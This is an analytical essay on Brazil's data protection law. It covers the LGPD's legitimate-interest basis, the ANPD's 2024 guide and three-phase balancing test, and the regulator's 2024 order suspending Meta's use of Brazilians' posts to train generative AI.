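# Brazil's 2024 guidance on legitimate interest and the use of personal data to train AI

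## Legitimate interest in Brazilian law and the origin of the guide

In Brazil, whether a company may train artificial intelligence on people's posts without asking them depends largely on a legal concept called legitimate interest. It allows an organisation to use personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a lawful interest and the rights of the people behind the data do not outweigh that interest. In February 2024 the ANPD, the country's data protection regulator, published a guide to the concept. Five months later it suspended Meta's use of Brazilians' data to train generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). One of its directors, Miriam Wimmer, saw "strong indications" that legitimate interest did not cover the training, according to *Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a statement by the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil praising the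 suspension. *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the choice of legal basis for AI training as a key issue for data protection authorities worldwide.

### The provisions on legitimate interest

The Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), known as the LGPD, protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, or an unsigned post if a reader could work out who wrote it. The data subject is the person the data are about, and the controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, including collection, storage, reproduction and extraction, so it includes training a model on personal data. The LGPD also applies to processing on servers abroad if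 the processing serves to offer goods or services in Brazil or uses the data of people who are there.

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and article 7 lists ten. The first is consent, and others include a legal duty of the controller and the performance of a contract with the data subject. The ninth, legitimate interest (article 7, IX), covers processing that is necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, except where the data subject's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail and require protection of the data.

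That exception makes the ninth basis harder to apply than most of the others. A controller that relies on legitimate interest must itself weigh its interests against someone else's rights before the regulator has looked at anything, whereas one that relies on a contract can point to the contract. The ANPD's guide, *Hipóteses legais de tratamento de dados pessoais* (Teófilo, Costa and colleagues, 2024), therefore calls for a careful, reasoned analysis of each case in advance and provides a three-part balancing test for it.

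Article 10 narrows the basis by requiring that the controller's purposes be legitimate and arise from concrete situations. Teófilo and colleagues take "concrete" to mean real, clear and precise. This can include uses in the near future but not speculative ones, so a company could not stockpile data just because they might be useful later. The article gives two examples of acceptable purposes and leaves the list open. The first is supporting and promoting the controller's own activities, which is broad enough to include much product development. The second is protecting the data subject's exercise of rights, or providing services that benefit the data subject, while respecting that person's legitimate expectations.

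A legitimate expectation is what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data in the given context. The guide treats these expectations as part of the weighing whatever the controller's purpose. Article 10 uses the phrase only in its second example, so a company promoting its own activities might otherwise argue that it could ignore expectations.

Article 10 also requires the controller to process only the data strictly necessary for its purpose and to take steps to make the processing transparent. It allows the ANPD to ask the controller for an impact report, which describes processing that could endanger people's rights and the measures that reduce the risk. Under article 38, the report must cover at least the types of data, the methods of collection and security, and the controller's analysis of its safeguards. Article 37 adds a duty to keep records of processing, "especially"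 when it rests on legitimate interest, but does not specify what a record of the weighing should contain.

The Congresso Nacional wrote a separate list of legal bases for sensitive data, which covers racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, membership of a union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health, sexual life, genetics and biometrics. Article 11 allows the use of such data with specific and separate consent, or where it is indispensable for one of seven purposes, including health care by professionals and the prevention of fraud when people identify themselves to electronic systems. Legitimate interest is not on the list, so the guide rules it out for sensitive data. In the guide's example, a clinic that wants to use patients' medical records to improve its administration must find another legal basis, however reasonable that aim may be.

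The omission matters a great deal for social media. Article 11 extends to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may cause harm to the data subject. People post about their health, religion and politics, and a company that trains on posts in bulk will have trouble keeping such material out. Weighing the company's interests against users' rights cannot solve this problem, because that test is part of legitimate interest, which is not an available legal basis for processing sensitive data.

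Article 14 requires that any processing of children's and adolescents' data serve their best interest, and its first paragraph requires specific consent from a parent or guardian for children's data. Read literally, that paragraph rules out legitimate interest as a basis for processing children's data. In May 2023, however, the ANPD issued an interpretive statement, Enunciado nº 1, that allows controllers to use any basis in article 7 or article 11, provided that the best interest of the child or adolescent prevails in the particular case. Teófilo and colleagues add that legitimate interest tends to be suitable when the controller already deals directly with the child and the processing protects or benefits the child. A school that logs pupils' use of its wi-fi to keep them safe online might meet this test, but a geography app that shows children advertisements for sugary food would not.

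Under article 18, § 2 of the LGPD, data subjects can object to processing that rests on a basis other than consent only where the controller has failed to comply with the law. Someone who gave consent can withdraw it at any time and for any reason (article 8, § 5), but as the statute is worded, someone whose data a company uses under legitimate interest has no equivalent right to stop lawful processing. An opt-out form open to everyone therefore lets people object in more cases than § 2 does.

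### Why public posts are not free to use

Article 7 of the LGPD limits the use of personal data even when anyone can read them online. Under § 3, a controller that processes publicly accessible data must consider the purpose, the good faith and the public interest that justified making them available. Under § 4, a controller doesn't need consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the data subjects' rights and the principles of the LGPD still apply. § 7, which the Congresso Nacional added in 2019, permits further processing for new purposes if those purposes are legitimate and specific and the controller preserves the data subject's rights.

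Together, these paragraphs remove only the consent requirement. Article 7 allows processing "only" on the ten bases it lists, and the fact that data is public is not one of them. On the most natural reading, then, a company that collects public posts still needs one of the nine bases other than consent, and legitimate interest is the obvious candidate for AI training. The company must also follow the general principles in article 6, which include processing no more data than necessary and giving people clear information about how their data is used.

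The exemption in § 4 is also narrower than it looks. It covers only data that data subjects have made public about themselves, so if a man posts a photograph of his cousin, it does not apply to the cousin's data. The exemption refers to consent under article 7, and article 11 has no equivalent for sensitive data, so a post about a diagnosis does not lose its protection just because it is public. The purpose for which someone made the data public also matters. If a woman puts her telephone number in an advertisement for a second-hand sofa so that buyers can call her, a company that wants to use the number for something else must justify that use separately.

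### How the ANPD made the guide

Much of this wording is vague, and the ANPD had planned for some time to clarify it. In November 2022 it approved its regulatory agenda for 2023–2024, which included the LGPD's legal bases as item 7. Joacil Basílio Rael was the guide's rapporteur, the director who studies a proposal and recommends how the board should vote. His opinion, *Voto nº 2/2024/DIR-JR/CD/ANPD* (Rael, 2024), includes a history of the drafting.

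ANPD staff commented on a preliminary study between 27 June and 11 July 2023. The regulator then opened the study to comment on Participa + Brasil, a website for public consultations, on 16 August. The consultation was due to close on 15 September, but the ANPD extended it by fifteen days after requests from groups including a telecommunications industry body and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The team used the sixty-one contributions it received to write the first draft of the guide, and the ANPD's legal office gave its opinion on 16 January 2024.

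One contentious point in that opinion was the obligation to carry out the balancing test. Rael preferred the drafters' original wording to the legal office's recommendation. He reasoned that the test is a condition for using legitimate interest, not a mere formality, because it gives practical form to what the LGPD already requires. His main structural change was to move the discussion of fraud prevention to the end.

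The board voted in writing between 29 and 31 January. It had four members at the time, although the LGPD provides for five. The minutes, the ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 03/2024* (2024), show that the other three directors voted with Rael. The ANPD published the guide on 2 February 2024 as version 1.0.

### What force the guide has

Rael describes guides as "soft law" that the ANPD uses to set out good practice, whereas it issues binding rules as resolutions. Article 55-J, § 2, of the LGPD requires public consultation, a public hearing and a regulatory impact analysis before the ANPD adopts regulations. A guide needs none of these, so the 2023 consultation was voluntary. Rael does not mention an impact analysis among the steps the ANPD took.

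Resolutions and guides differ in what they can require. The ANPD's resolution on inspections and penalties (2021) obliges companies to hand over documents and submit to audits, and a company that refuses may face a charge of obstruction. The same resolution classes guides as guidance measures, alongside training courses and self-assessment tools, none of which counts as a sanction.

Departing from the guide does not in itself break the law, but a company would be unwise to ignore it. The LGPD gives the ANPD final authority within the administration to interpret the statute (article 55-J, XX), and the guide is the best available evidence of how the regulator will use that power, although judges can disagree with its interpretation. The guide presents the balancing test as a condition, which is awkward in a document that creates no obligations. If Rael is right, article 7 itself imposes the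 duty to weigh interests against rights, and only the guide's format for doing so is optional.

### Preventive measures and the ANPD's change of status

The ANPD can fine a company that breaches the LGPD up to 2% of the company's or its group's annual revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infraction, and can suspend or prohibit processing. It may apply these penalties only after proceedings in which the company has had a full opportunity to defend itself. For cases that cannot wait, the ANPD can issue a preventive measure, which is an order to stop likely harm while an inspection is still under way. The order is neither a penalty nor a final finding that the company broke the law. In the Meta case, the ANPD justified a preventive measure by citing an "imminent risk" of serious damage that would be irreparable or difficult to repair, as quoted in *AI and Personal Data* by the law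 firm Azevedo Sette. A company that disregards such an order risks further measures or penalties, according to *Relatório analítico de decisões da ANPD*, a review of the regulator's decisions by the law firm TozziniFreire.

The term "preventive measures" can mislead because the ANPD resolution also uses it for milder tools, such as warnings and compliance plans, in which a company commits to correcting problems by set dates. The urgent orders had a separate source, the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 10.474, de 26 de agosto de 2020* (2020), and the resolution expressly distinguishes them from these milder tools.

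The regulator that took these decisions was then the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), the National Data Protection Authority. In September 2025 the president turned it into an agency by provisional measure, which has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into law. Congress did so with *Lei nº 15.352, de 25 de fevereiro de 2026* (Congresso Nacional, 2026). The agency kept the initials ANPD, with Agência replacing Autoridade. The new law adds functional, administrative and financial autonomy to the technical and decision-making autonomy the ANPD already had, places it among the federal regulatory agencies and creates 200 posts for data protection specialists. Baumert (2026) reports in *Elevation of Brazil ANPD to federal regulator brings tougher enforcement tests* that the change also brings closer federal oversight and wider duties, notably over children's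 data. The agency inherits the old Authority's rights, obligations and pending lawsuits, and the new law does not withdraw the guide.

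## The balancing test and the records it requires

A controller relying on legitimate interest should complete the balancing test before it uses the data. Teófilo and colleagues divide the test into three phases: purpose, necessity, and balancing and safeguards. A failure in any phase rules out legitimate interest for that purpose, so a company with a good reason for using data can still fail the test if it collects too much.

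### Phase 1: purpose

The controller first checks what kind of data it is processing. If the data are sensitive, the test ends there. If they concern children or adolescents, extra requirements apply. The controller then identifies the interest, which Teófilo and colleagues define broadly as any benefit or gain that results from the processing. The interest can belong to the controller or to a third party, including society as a whole. In one of the guide's examples, a private university tells its 200 employees about a 10% discount at a language school. The interest is the language school's, since it may gain customers while the university gains nothing directly. The university still has to carry out the test.

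An interest is legitimate only if it is compatible with the law, arises from a concrete situation and is tied to legitimate, specific and explicit purposes. The first condition is usually the easiest to check. The essay collection *Para além da proteção de dados* (Bentes, Bioni and colleagues, 2023) cites an example from an earlier ANPD guide on elections, in which a campaign has no legitimate interest in canvassing by telemarketing because electoral rules forbid it.

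The guide's concreteness requirement excludes interests unconnected with the controller's current activities. Read literally, this would stop a company from relying on legitimate interest to process personal data for a new line of business, although the same passage accepts situations in the near future.

The purpose is narrower than the interest. A shop's interest might be to sell more, while its purpose might be to email last year's customers about a sale. The controller has to describe the purpose precisely enough for someone to weigh it against people's rights, and companies often don't. Bentes and colleagues report that in 2021 the ANPD examined the privacy policy of Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp, and found "improving services" and "personalising features" too generic to support legitimate interest.

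In *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil*, their organisation's submission to the consultation on the draft, Mendonça, Martins and Santos (2023) asked the ANPD to make the same point in the guide. They argued that "service improvement" could justify almost anything. They compared it with a company studying browsing patterns to improve its website's layout, where clicks on each button are clearly relevant and a behavioural profile of every visitor is excessive. The published guide doesn't list purposes that are too vague, and one of its examples treats "improving the app" as a plausible educational purpose without objecting to the wording.

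### Phase 2: necessity

In the second phase, the controller asks whether it could reasonably achieve the purpose in a less intrusive way or without personal data. If it needs personal data, it may use only what is strictly necessary.

This requires matching the data to the purposes. WhatsApp had published the categories of data it processed and the purposes it pursued, but not which categories each purpose required, so the ANPD could not find that WhatsApp had met the necessity requirement. Bentes and colleagues conclude that a controller should ask whether the data are strictly necessary for the purpose, not whether the activity is necessary for its interest. The guide's template includes both questions, but the one about the data is harder to satisfy, because a company that defines its interest as running a certain service will always find that running the service is necessary.

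### Phase 3: balancing and safeguards

The controller now has to look at the processing from the data subject's side and ask whether people would reasonably expect it. It need not consider any particular person, only what people could accept in that situation. Teófilo and colleagues list four factors:

- whether the controller already has a relationship with the data subject;
- where the data came from, and whether the controller collected them directly, received them from someone else or took them from public sources;
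- the context and period of collection;
- whether the original purpose of the collection is compatible with the new use.

The list is open and the factors carry no fixed weights. The guide also mentions how intrusive the processing is and whether people have a way to exercise their rights. Mendonça and colleagues had proposed both criteria, and parts of the passage follow their submission almost word for word.

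The controller bears the burden of proof. When the ANPD added "legitimate expectation" to its official glossary in March 2024, its staff proposed defining it as a demonstration by the controller. *Voto nº 5/2024/DIR-AS/CD/ANPD* (Sabbat, 2024), the opinion that the board adopted, redefined it as the data subject's own reasonable expectation, "which must be demonstrated by the controller". The glossary keeps this wording.

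Besides weighing people's expectations, the controller has to identify how the processing could affect people, including their privacy, freedom of expression and protection from discrimination. It then has to decide how to reduce those risks and what to tell people.

Teófilo and colleagues write that the LGPD allows some negative impact but requires the controller to minimise it and to adopt safeguards that make its interest compatible with people's rights. A company can therefore change the outcome of the test by changing the processing, for instance by deleting data sooner. The guide sets no limit on the remaining impact, so two careful controllers could reach different answers on the same facts.

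Mendonça and colleagues describe a European case that was decided at this phase. In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority examined a system run by IAB Europe, an advertising industry body, which stored users' preferences in a cookie. The authority accepted that the interest was legitimate and that IAB Europe collected only the data it needed. But the system failed the balancing test because users did not know about the cookie and had no way to object.

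### Book offers and workplace surveillance

In the guide's fifth example, a private university with its own publishing house sends students, teachers and other staff offers on books and cultural products by email and through its mobile app. Teófilo and colleagues do not set out their analysis phase by phase, but most of it fits the template.

In phase 1, the university's interest is promoting its own activities, which article 10 expressly accepts. The law does not forbid the messages, the situation is concrete, and the purpose is specific. Contact details are not normally sensitive data. In phase 2, the university concluded that it had no less intrusive way to publicise the offers. In phase 3, the university already has a relationship with the recipients, who can reasonably expect a university that publishes books to tell them about books. They may also benefit from the discounts. The university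 does not share its mailing list with anyone, and recipients can unsubscribe in the emails or in the app. The guide concludes that the interest can be legitimate.

Phase 2 is the weak part of this example. The guide reports the university's view that nothing less intrusive would work, but does not examine it. A notice on the university's website would reach many of the same people without using anyone's email address. It would probably sell fewer books, and the guide does not indicate how much effectiveness a controller must give up for privacy.

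In the seventh example, a company installs software that tracks its employees' activities, uses their webcams and records everything they type, in order to measure productivity and detect leaks of confidential information. Both aims are understandable, but Teófilo and colleagues find that the collection goes far beyond what those aims require. Employees are also in a vulnerable position and have no effective way to object. The company cannot rely on legitimate interest, and according to the guide, the processing should not take place.

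The conclusion about the company would be the same even if it had told employees about the software and described it in its privacy policy, because nobody would reasonably expect an employer to collect so much. Failing to inform people can still count against a controller, as in the guide's example of a geography app that shows children advertisements. The children had no legitimate expectation of advertising partly because the privacy policy did not mention it. A controller therefore has to inform people, but describing the processing in a policy does not by itself create a legitimate expectation.

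The surveillance example also shows why the four factors cannot simply be added up. The employer has a prior relationship with its employees and collects the data directly from them, which would normally count in its favour. Here the relationship counts against the employer because it makes it hard for employees to refuse.

### Children's and adolescents' data

When the data concern children or adolescents, their best interest takes priority in all three phases. The controller must keep a justification that can show:

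- what it considered to be the child's or adolescent's best interest;
- which criteria it used to weigh their rights against its own interest or a third party's;
- that the processing does not create disproportionate or excessive risks or impacts for them.

For minors' data, if the test is inconclusive or the controller cannot find adequate safeguards, the controller must use another legal basis. The guide has no equivalent rule for adults. It bars processing of their data when their rights prevail in the test, but does not specify what happens when the result is unclear.

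The guide applies these criteria to a shopping centre that wants to install security cameras, which could also help find lost children. The centre's team finds the plan compatible with the children's best interest but recommends fewer cameras, strict limits on who can see the footage, a shorter storage period and notices to visitors. The team also rules out biometric analysis, which would turn the images into sensitive data. Teófilo and colleagues accept legitimate interest here, but the centre must still prepare an impact report because the risk is high.

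Azevedo Sette Advogados note that this was the second time the ANPD had accepted legitimate interest for children's data. Mendonça and colleagues had argued against it. They reasoned that a balancing test assumes either side might win, whereas article 14 requires the child's best interest to prevail. In their view, the child's best interest is a filter applied before any weighing, and there is nothing to weigh if the controller's interest can never win. They wanted controllers to use only the legal bases in article 11, and suggested that the one for fraud prevention and security could cover the shopping centre's cameras.

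Their logical point is good, though it is less damaging if the test is meant to check whether the controller's interest and the child's coincide. The proposed alternative is harder to accept, because the fraud and security basis covers only identification and authentication in electronic systems, and a corridor camera does not authenticate anyone. The guide also calls for a strict reading of that basis.

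Mendonça and colleagues also asked for firmer rules in case the ANPD kept legitimate interest. The draft stated that its use for children's data "tends to be residual", and they wanted an express rule that controllers could use it only as a last resort. The final guide omits both the rule and the original sentence. They wanted the guide to require a direct prior relationship and a purpose that protects or benefits the child. The guide keeps these as indications only, and calls for additional caution where they are absent.

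### Records and impact reports

The guide suggests that when the legal basis is legitimate interest, the records required by article 37 could include the balancing test. These records could cover the nature of the data, why the interest is legitimate, how it was weighed against people's rights and whether the processing is compatible with their expectations. For children's data, they could also include evidence that the children's best interest prevailed.

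Each specific purpose needs its own test. If a controller later wants to use the same data for something else, it must reconsider which legal basis applies, and the guide recommends a new test if that basis is again legitimate interest. For example, a test for sending customers their invoices would be of little use to a company that now wants to analyse their purchases.

Annex II contains a template that takes the controller through the three phases and ends with a yes-or-no answer on whether it can use legitimate interest for the processing. The template has spaces for the date, later updates and the name of the person who filled it in. Controllers may adapt it or use another method that complies with the LGPD.

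The test can be brief where the impact is clearly low, but should be more detailed and robust for "new technologies based on massive quantities of personal data". That phrase is the closest the guide comes to mentioning AI. The guide does not explain what the extra detail should cover, and none of its seven examples involves training a model.

High-risk processing also calls for an impact report, which can incorporate the balancing test. AGU (2025), the federal government's legal service, lists the criteria for high risk in an opinion on a draft guide to such processing. They include large scale, significant effects on people's interests and fundamental rights, emerging or innovative technologies, surveillance of publicly accessible areas, fully automated decisions, and the use of sensitive data or the data of children, adolescents or older people. Using children's data does not by itself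 make processing high-risk, so the controller has to consider the other criteria as well.

None of these documents has to be public. Mendonça and colleagues had asked the ANPD to recommend that every controller publish a version of its test, or at least explain the balancing in its privacy policy. They also wanted the public to have access to the tests during inspections and penalty proceedings. The final guide asks controllers to give people enough information to judge whether the processing meets their expectations, but it does not recommend publishing the test.

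### Whether the test is compulsory

Brazilian lawyers had wanted guidance for some time. Legalmondo's *Brazil*, a practitioner's summary of the guide, says companies had long regarded legitimate interest as risky because it was unclear how to do the balancing test. The lawyer Felipe Palhares found the guide broadly in line with existing interpretations. But in *O legítimo interesse na visão da ANPD*, an article for the business newspaper Valor Econômico, Palhares (2024) objected that the guide creates a duty to document the test when the LGPD does not expressly require this.

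The guide is inconsistent about whether the balancing test is mandatory. It states that processing "must be preceded" by the test, but two pages later it calls the test "good practice" and a recommended measure. For a third party's interest, it first recommends a test and then requires one in the language school example. Its discussion of impact reports refers to the test "if carried out".

Palhares thinks the requirement will be a heavy burden, especially for small and medium-sized companies. Almost every organisation relies on legitimate interest for something, if only to store the contact details of people who email it, and a large company might have to produce hundreds of documents. He also thinks the ANPD chose the wrong instrument, since it could have issued a resolution or an interpretive statement. The AGU's later opinion supports him on the choice of instrument. In it, the AGU states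 that ANPD guides cannot lay down rules and advises staff to remove wording from the draft on high-risk processing that might suggest otherwise. The wording "must be preceded" is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The requirement, however, predates 2024. Data Privacy Brasil's *O legitimo interesse na LGPD* (2021) had discussed whether the test was compulsory, and Bentes and colleagues show that the ANPD had already called for one in its 2021 note on WhatsApp and its guides on elections and the public sector. The ANPD's position has therefore been consistent, but repeating the requirement in non-binding documents does not make it compulsory.

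Separating the balancing test from the written record of it resolves much of the disagreement. If Rael is right that the law itself requires the test, a controller must do it before processing any data, or it won't know whether it has a legal basis. The LGPD does not expressly require a separate written test, but article 6, X, requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a company with no written record will struggle to prove that it did the test.

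Palhares's objection is therefore strongest for routine, low-risk processing, where a formal document may add little protection. Even there the burden may be lighter than he suggests, because he counts one test for each processing operation, whereas the guide asks for one per purpose and accepts a short test when the impact is low. He still gives the same practical advice as the ANPD, since he expects the regulator to treat a missing test as a breach of the accountability principle and considers keeping internal records much less harmful than a fine.

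### Objection and opt-out

Under the guide, as under article 18 of the LGPD, people have a right to object when the processing breaches that law. Yet its template includes a question about whether people will have an easy way to unsubscribe, object and request the deletion of their data, under a heading that mentions both opt-out and objection. In the book and language school examples, people can stop the messages even though the processing is lawful.

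The two positions are compatible if an opt-out is a safeguard and objection is a right. A controller offers an opt-out to reduce the impact of the processing, which can help the processing pass phase 3. Some processing might not pass without an opt-out, which then becomes a practical condition for using legitimate interest. Mendonça and colleagues wanted the guide to go further and make effective ways of exercising rights, including objection, a condition for any use of legitimate interest.

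The limit on objection may also matter less than it seems. According to Teófilo and colleagues, people can object if they disagree with the controller's assessment or believe that the processing violates their legitimate expectations and therefore the LGPD. The processing is lawful only if the controller weighed the interests correctly, so almost any serious disagreement about the weighing is also a claim that the processing is unlawful. But the controller decides first whether the objection is justified. Someone whose objection it rejects can petition the ANPD, though the processing may continue until the ANPD acts. An opt-out avoids this problem because the person doesn't have to prove anything.

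The ANPD has been preparing binding rules on data subjects' rights. In a separate opinion on the draft, written before the public consultation, AGU (2025) reports that the ANPD's impact analysis found obstacles to exercising several rights, including objection. ANPD's *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, still lists these rights as a priority item and names article 18 among the provisions that need regulation.

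## Why the ANPD suspended Meta's AI training

On 22 May 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide so it could train generative AI on what people posted on Facebook and Instagram. Lima and Augustini's *O caso ANPD v. Meta* links the change to Llama 3, the company's language model at the time. The new policy took effect on 26 June in Brazil, which had about 102 million active Facebook users.

The training data could include posts, photos, captions, public web pages and data that Meta licensed from others. Meta excluded private messages with friends and family, but not people without accounts. In passages that Azevedo Sette quotes, Meta states that it may process information about someone who appears in another person's photo or is mentioned in a caption.

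Meta told users in the European Union and the United Kingdom about the change on 4 June. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 national data protection authorities, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan in the EU after Ireland's regulator objected. Meta sent no message to Brazilians, who learned of the change through coverage of the European dispute.

On 26 June the consumer institute Idec complained to the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority. In Idec's *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024), it asked them to suspend the change and to bar Meta from training on personal data without prior consent. Idec later described the suspension as the result of this complaint. A technical note by the ANPD (2025) confirms that the regulator received it, but Future of Privacy Forum describes the inspection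 as one that the ANPD opened on its own initiative. By Idec's own account, the ANPD had already told the news site Aos Fatos on 19 June that it would question Meta about the lack of notice. The complaint may have hurried the inspection along, but the regulator was already interested. (The ANPD's note gives the file number as 00261.004509/2024-36. Future of Privacy Forum's version differs by one digit and appears to be a slip.)

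### The order of 2 July

On 2 July, the ANPD published Despacho Decisório 20/2024, a preventive measure that adopted the reasoning of Miriam Wimmer's Vote 11/2024. The order suspended the part of the policy that dealt with AI training. It also separately suspended the use of personal data for that training across all of Meta's products, including the data of non-users. Suspending the policy alone would have achieved little, since Meta could have kept using the data without telling anyone.

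Meta had five working days to produce a policy without the training section and a statement confirming that it had stopped using personal data to train AI. It faced a fine of R$50,000 for each day of non-compliance. At that rate, the total would have taken 1,000 days to reach R$50 million, the LGPD's cap on an ordinary fine, so the daily fine can't have been much of a threat.

*A ANPD e a Governança em Rede* (Tonin, Cella and Stafforti, 2024) traces the ANPD's power partly to Brazil's general law on administrative procedure, which lets an authority take precautionary steps against an imminent risk before it hears the party concerned. Wimmer therefore judged whether violations looked likely, and her findings are provisional. The case for urgency was that harm from training may be hard to undo. A company can delete a post from a database, but it can't easily remove the post's influence from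 a model already trained on it. For the same reason, the order came too late for any data Meta had already used.

Wimmer grouped the problems under four headings: the legal basis, transparency, the exercise of rights and children's data. On the legal basis, she gave several reasons why legitimate interest did not seem to cover the training, beginning with sensitive data.

### Sensitive data

Wimmer relied here on the statute, which rules out legitimate interest as a basis for processing sensitive data. Article 11, § 1 extends this rule to processing that reveals sensitive data and may cause harm, so the rule can apply even when a post doesn't state its author's religion but the processing reveals it. She quoted the inspection staff's view that the material was "immediately" sensitive because indiscriminate processing of photos, videos and recordings can reveal political, religious and union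 ties and sexual preferences.

That word matters because almost any large collection of posts will contain some that reveal such things. If the mere possibility is enough, no company could rely on legitimate interest to train AI on social media posts in bulk. The same problem would affect search engines that index public posts and companies that archive every mention of their brand, since they handle the same material.

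The statute doesn't require such a broad reading. Under § 1, the processing must reveal sensitive data and also be capable of causing harm, but the staff's sentence establishes only that it could reveal something. The guide also supports a narrower reading. In its shopping centre example, camera footage becomes sensitive if someone runs biometric analysis on it, even though plain footage of a crowd will also show headscarves and crucifixes. The same example counts against Idec's claim that training on photos obviously involves biometric data.

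A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. Meta planned to use posts in bulk, and its policy described no way of separating sensitive posts, such as those about a diagnosis, from the rest. It therefore had no apparent legal basis for using the sensitive ones. Under this version, a company that filtered out sensitive posts could still try to rely on legitimate interest for the others. The ANPD has not chosen between the two versions, and it left the treatment of sensitive data open when it let training resume in August.

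Padua, in *You shall understand what you regulate*, thinks the ANPD misunderstood the technology. In his view, it pictured something like a recommendation algorithm, which links data to a particular user and treats age, clicks or likes as variables. With a large language model, software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict the next one. Padua tested a tokeniser of the kind Llama uses on an invented sentence giving a man's name, nationality, profession, age and taxpayer number. It produced 24 tokens, splitting the surname Monteiro into "Monte" and "iro" and the taxpayer number into several chunks. Such a sequence hardly ever recurs, so he reasons that the model will give it a probability close to zero. He concludes that sensitive information is "basically meaningless" for training, unless the data leak before tokenisation.

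Padua is right that a language model doesn't keep a file on each user, and this bears on how much harm training is likely to do. But it doesn't answer the legal point, because collecting and storing posts already counts as processing, and Meta has to do both before tokenising the text. Tokenising doesn't hide the data either, since Padua's 24 tokens, read in order, spell out the man's name and number. Language models sometimes memorise rare passages and repeat them word for word, so rarity is not much protection. Padua's example is also a line of text, while the staff's sentence was about photos, video and audio.

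### What users could expect

Wimmer found that the training would go against users' legitimate expectations even if it involved no sensitive data. People had posted mainly to keep in touch with family and friends, often long before the policy change, and could not reasonably have expected Meta to train AI on their posts. Azevedo Sette adds that the first Facebook users may never have heard of generative AI when they joined.

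The Future of Privacy Forum connects this finding to article 10 of the LGPD. The facts Wimmer picked out also match two factors in the guide: the context and period of collection, and whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose. The guide's other two factors are more favourable to Meta, which had a relationship with its users and collected their posts directly. Article 7, § 3, makes the original purpose relevant even when the data are public. Training a model on a public post is a different use from having strangers read it, even if, as Meta could argue, people who write public posts don't get to choose their readers.

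The finding is more convincing for old posts than for new ones. Someone who posts today, knowing that Meta trains on posts, has different expectations from someone who posted holiday photos in 2012, yet the order covered both. The ANPD also did not address whether it matters if the data came from Meta's own platforms or from elsewhere, as Future of Privacy Forum notes. It should matter under the guide's factors, because Meta may have no relationship with the author of a blog it copies.

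According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ANPD thought a controller could meet people's expectations by giving them clear and precise information and effective ways to exercise their rights. Meta could do both for future posts. A notice in 2024 probably couldn't change what somebody expected when posting in 2012, although it would give that person a chance to refuse.

Idec had also cited the guide's rule against interests unrelated to the controller's current activities, pointing out that Meta's generative AI was not available to its Brazilian users. This argument is weak because Meta was already developing Llama, and the rule concerns what the controller does, regardless of where it has launched the product.

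### Purpose and necessity

Wimmer also concluded that the training seemed to breach the principles of purpose and necessity. In Lima and Augustini's paragraph-by-paragraph account, these breaches follow from the failure to meet people's expectations. Neither they nor the Future of Privacy Forum reports a separate analysis of necessity, which is its own phase in the guide. That analysis would have covered whether Meta could have trained an adequate model on fewer posts, on licensed text or on posts with the names removed. It might also have covered why Meta needed photos as well as text, or posts from 2010 as well as recent ones.

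Outsiders can't easily answer these questions. Since the controller bears the burden of proof, the ANPD could reasonably base at least a provisional order on Meta's failure to answer them. The order therefore doesn't help other developers judge how much data is too much. This may be the most awkward part of the test for AI training, because developers generally expect more data to produce a better model, so "strictly necessary" sets no obvious limit.

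Idec had given the ANPD a fuller argument about purpose. It contended that training AI is a means, not a purpose, and that Meta had not explained which model it was training or what users would gain from it. Meta's stated aim, to "develop and improve AI", is hardly more specific than the "improving services" that the ANPD had found too generic in WhatsApp's policy in 2021. Meta could have named the model and the products it planned to put it in, even if, as a developer could argue, a general-purpose model has no single end use and nobody can list its uses in advance.

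Wimmer's reasons concerned the data Meta wanted to use and what it had told people. A company could accept all of them and still have a legitimate interest in building a model. Padua reads the ANPD's decision more broadly, as denying that Meta has any legitimate interest in training language models.

### Notice to users

The vote cites the guide's transparency rule, under which people should get clear and extensive information about the purpose and duration of the processing, their rights and the channels for exercising them. Meta had told Europeans about the change through emails and app notifications, but Brazilians could find it only by looking at the updated policy in Meta's privacy centre. Azevedo Sette report that Meta mentioned the future benefits of generative AI only vaguely and did not adequately explain how it used personal data to achieve them.

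A policy page does little to inform people about a use they have no reason to expect, and Meta could hardly argue that notifying users was impractical after it had emailed users in Europe. Meta might answer that the LGPD does not require individual messages in this situation, because its express duty to tell people in advance about a change of purpose (article 9, § 2) applies to processing based on consent. Europe is also an imperfect comparison, since Meta was following a different law there and the emails did not save the plan.

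In their report, the inspection staff were especially concerned about non-users, who had even less chance of finding out because people without a Facebook account have no reason to read Facebook's privacy policy.

### The eight steps to an objection

Meta let Brazilians object through an online form. To reach it, an Instagram user had to open the profile menu, scroll down to "About" and open the privacy policy. The user then had to open a second menu, choose "Other policies and articles", find the page on generative AI and search its text for the link to the right to object. The eighth step was to fill in the form and give a reason. Europeans received a direct link and needed three clicks. Idec, which counted nine steps in Brazil, called the design manipulative.

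Wimmer based this ground on guidance other than the guide on legitimate interest. The ANPD's guide to cookies recommends simple and intuitive tools for exercising rights, and Azevedo Sette report that the ANPD considered its general guidelines fully applicable to AI training. In 2021 the ANPD had also recommended that Meta make the information on how to exercise these rights prominent in WhatsApp's privacy policy.

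Article 18, § 2, covers only objections to unlawful processing, and if the training was unlawful, reducing the steps to reach the objection form would not have made it lawful. The number of steps matters more for the balancing test, because a safeguard that few people will find doesn't count for much in Meta's favor.

The demand for a reason fits the wording of § 2, which requires a person objecting under it to allege a breach. In practice, it left users to make a legal argument, and Idec pointed out that most of them don't know what legitimate interest is. Idec added that Meta confirmed requests automatically, so the demand seemed to serve only to discourage people.

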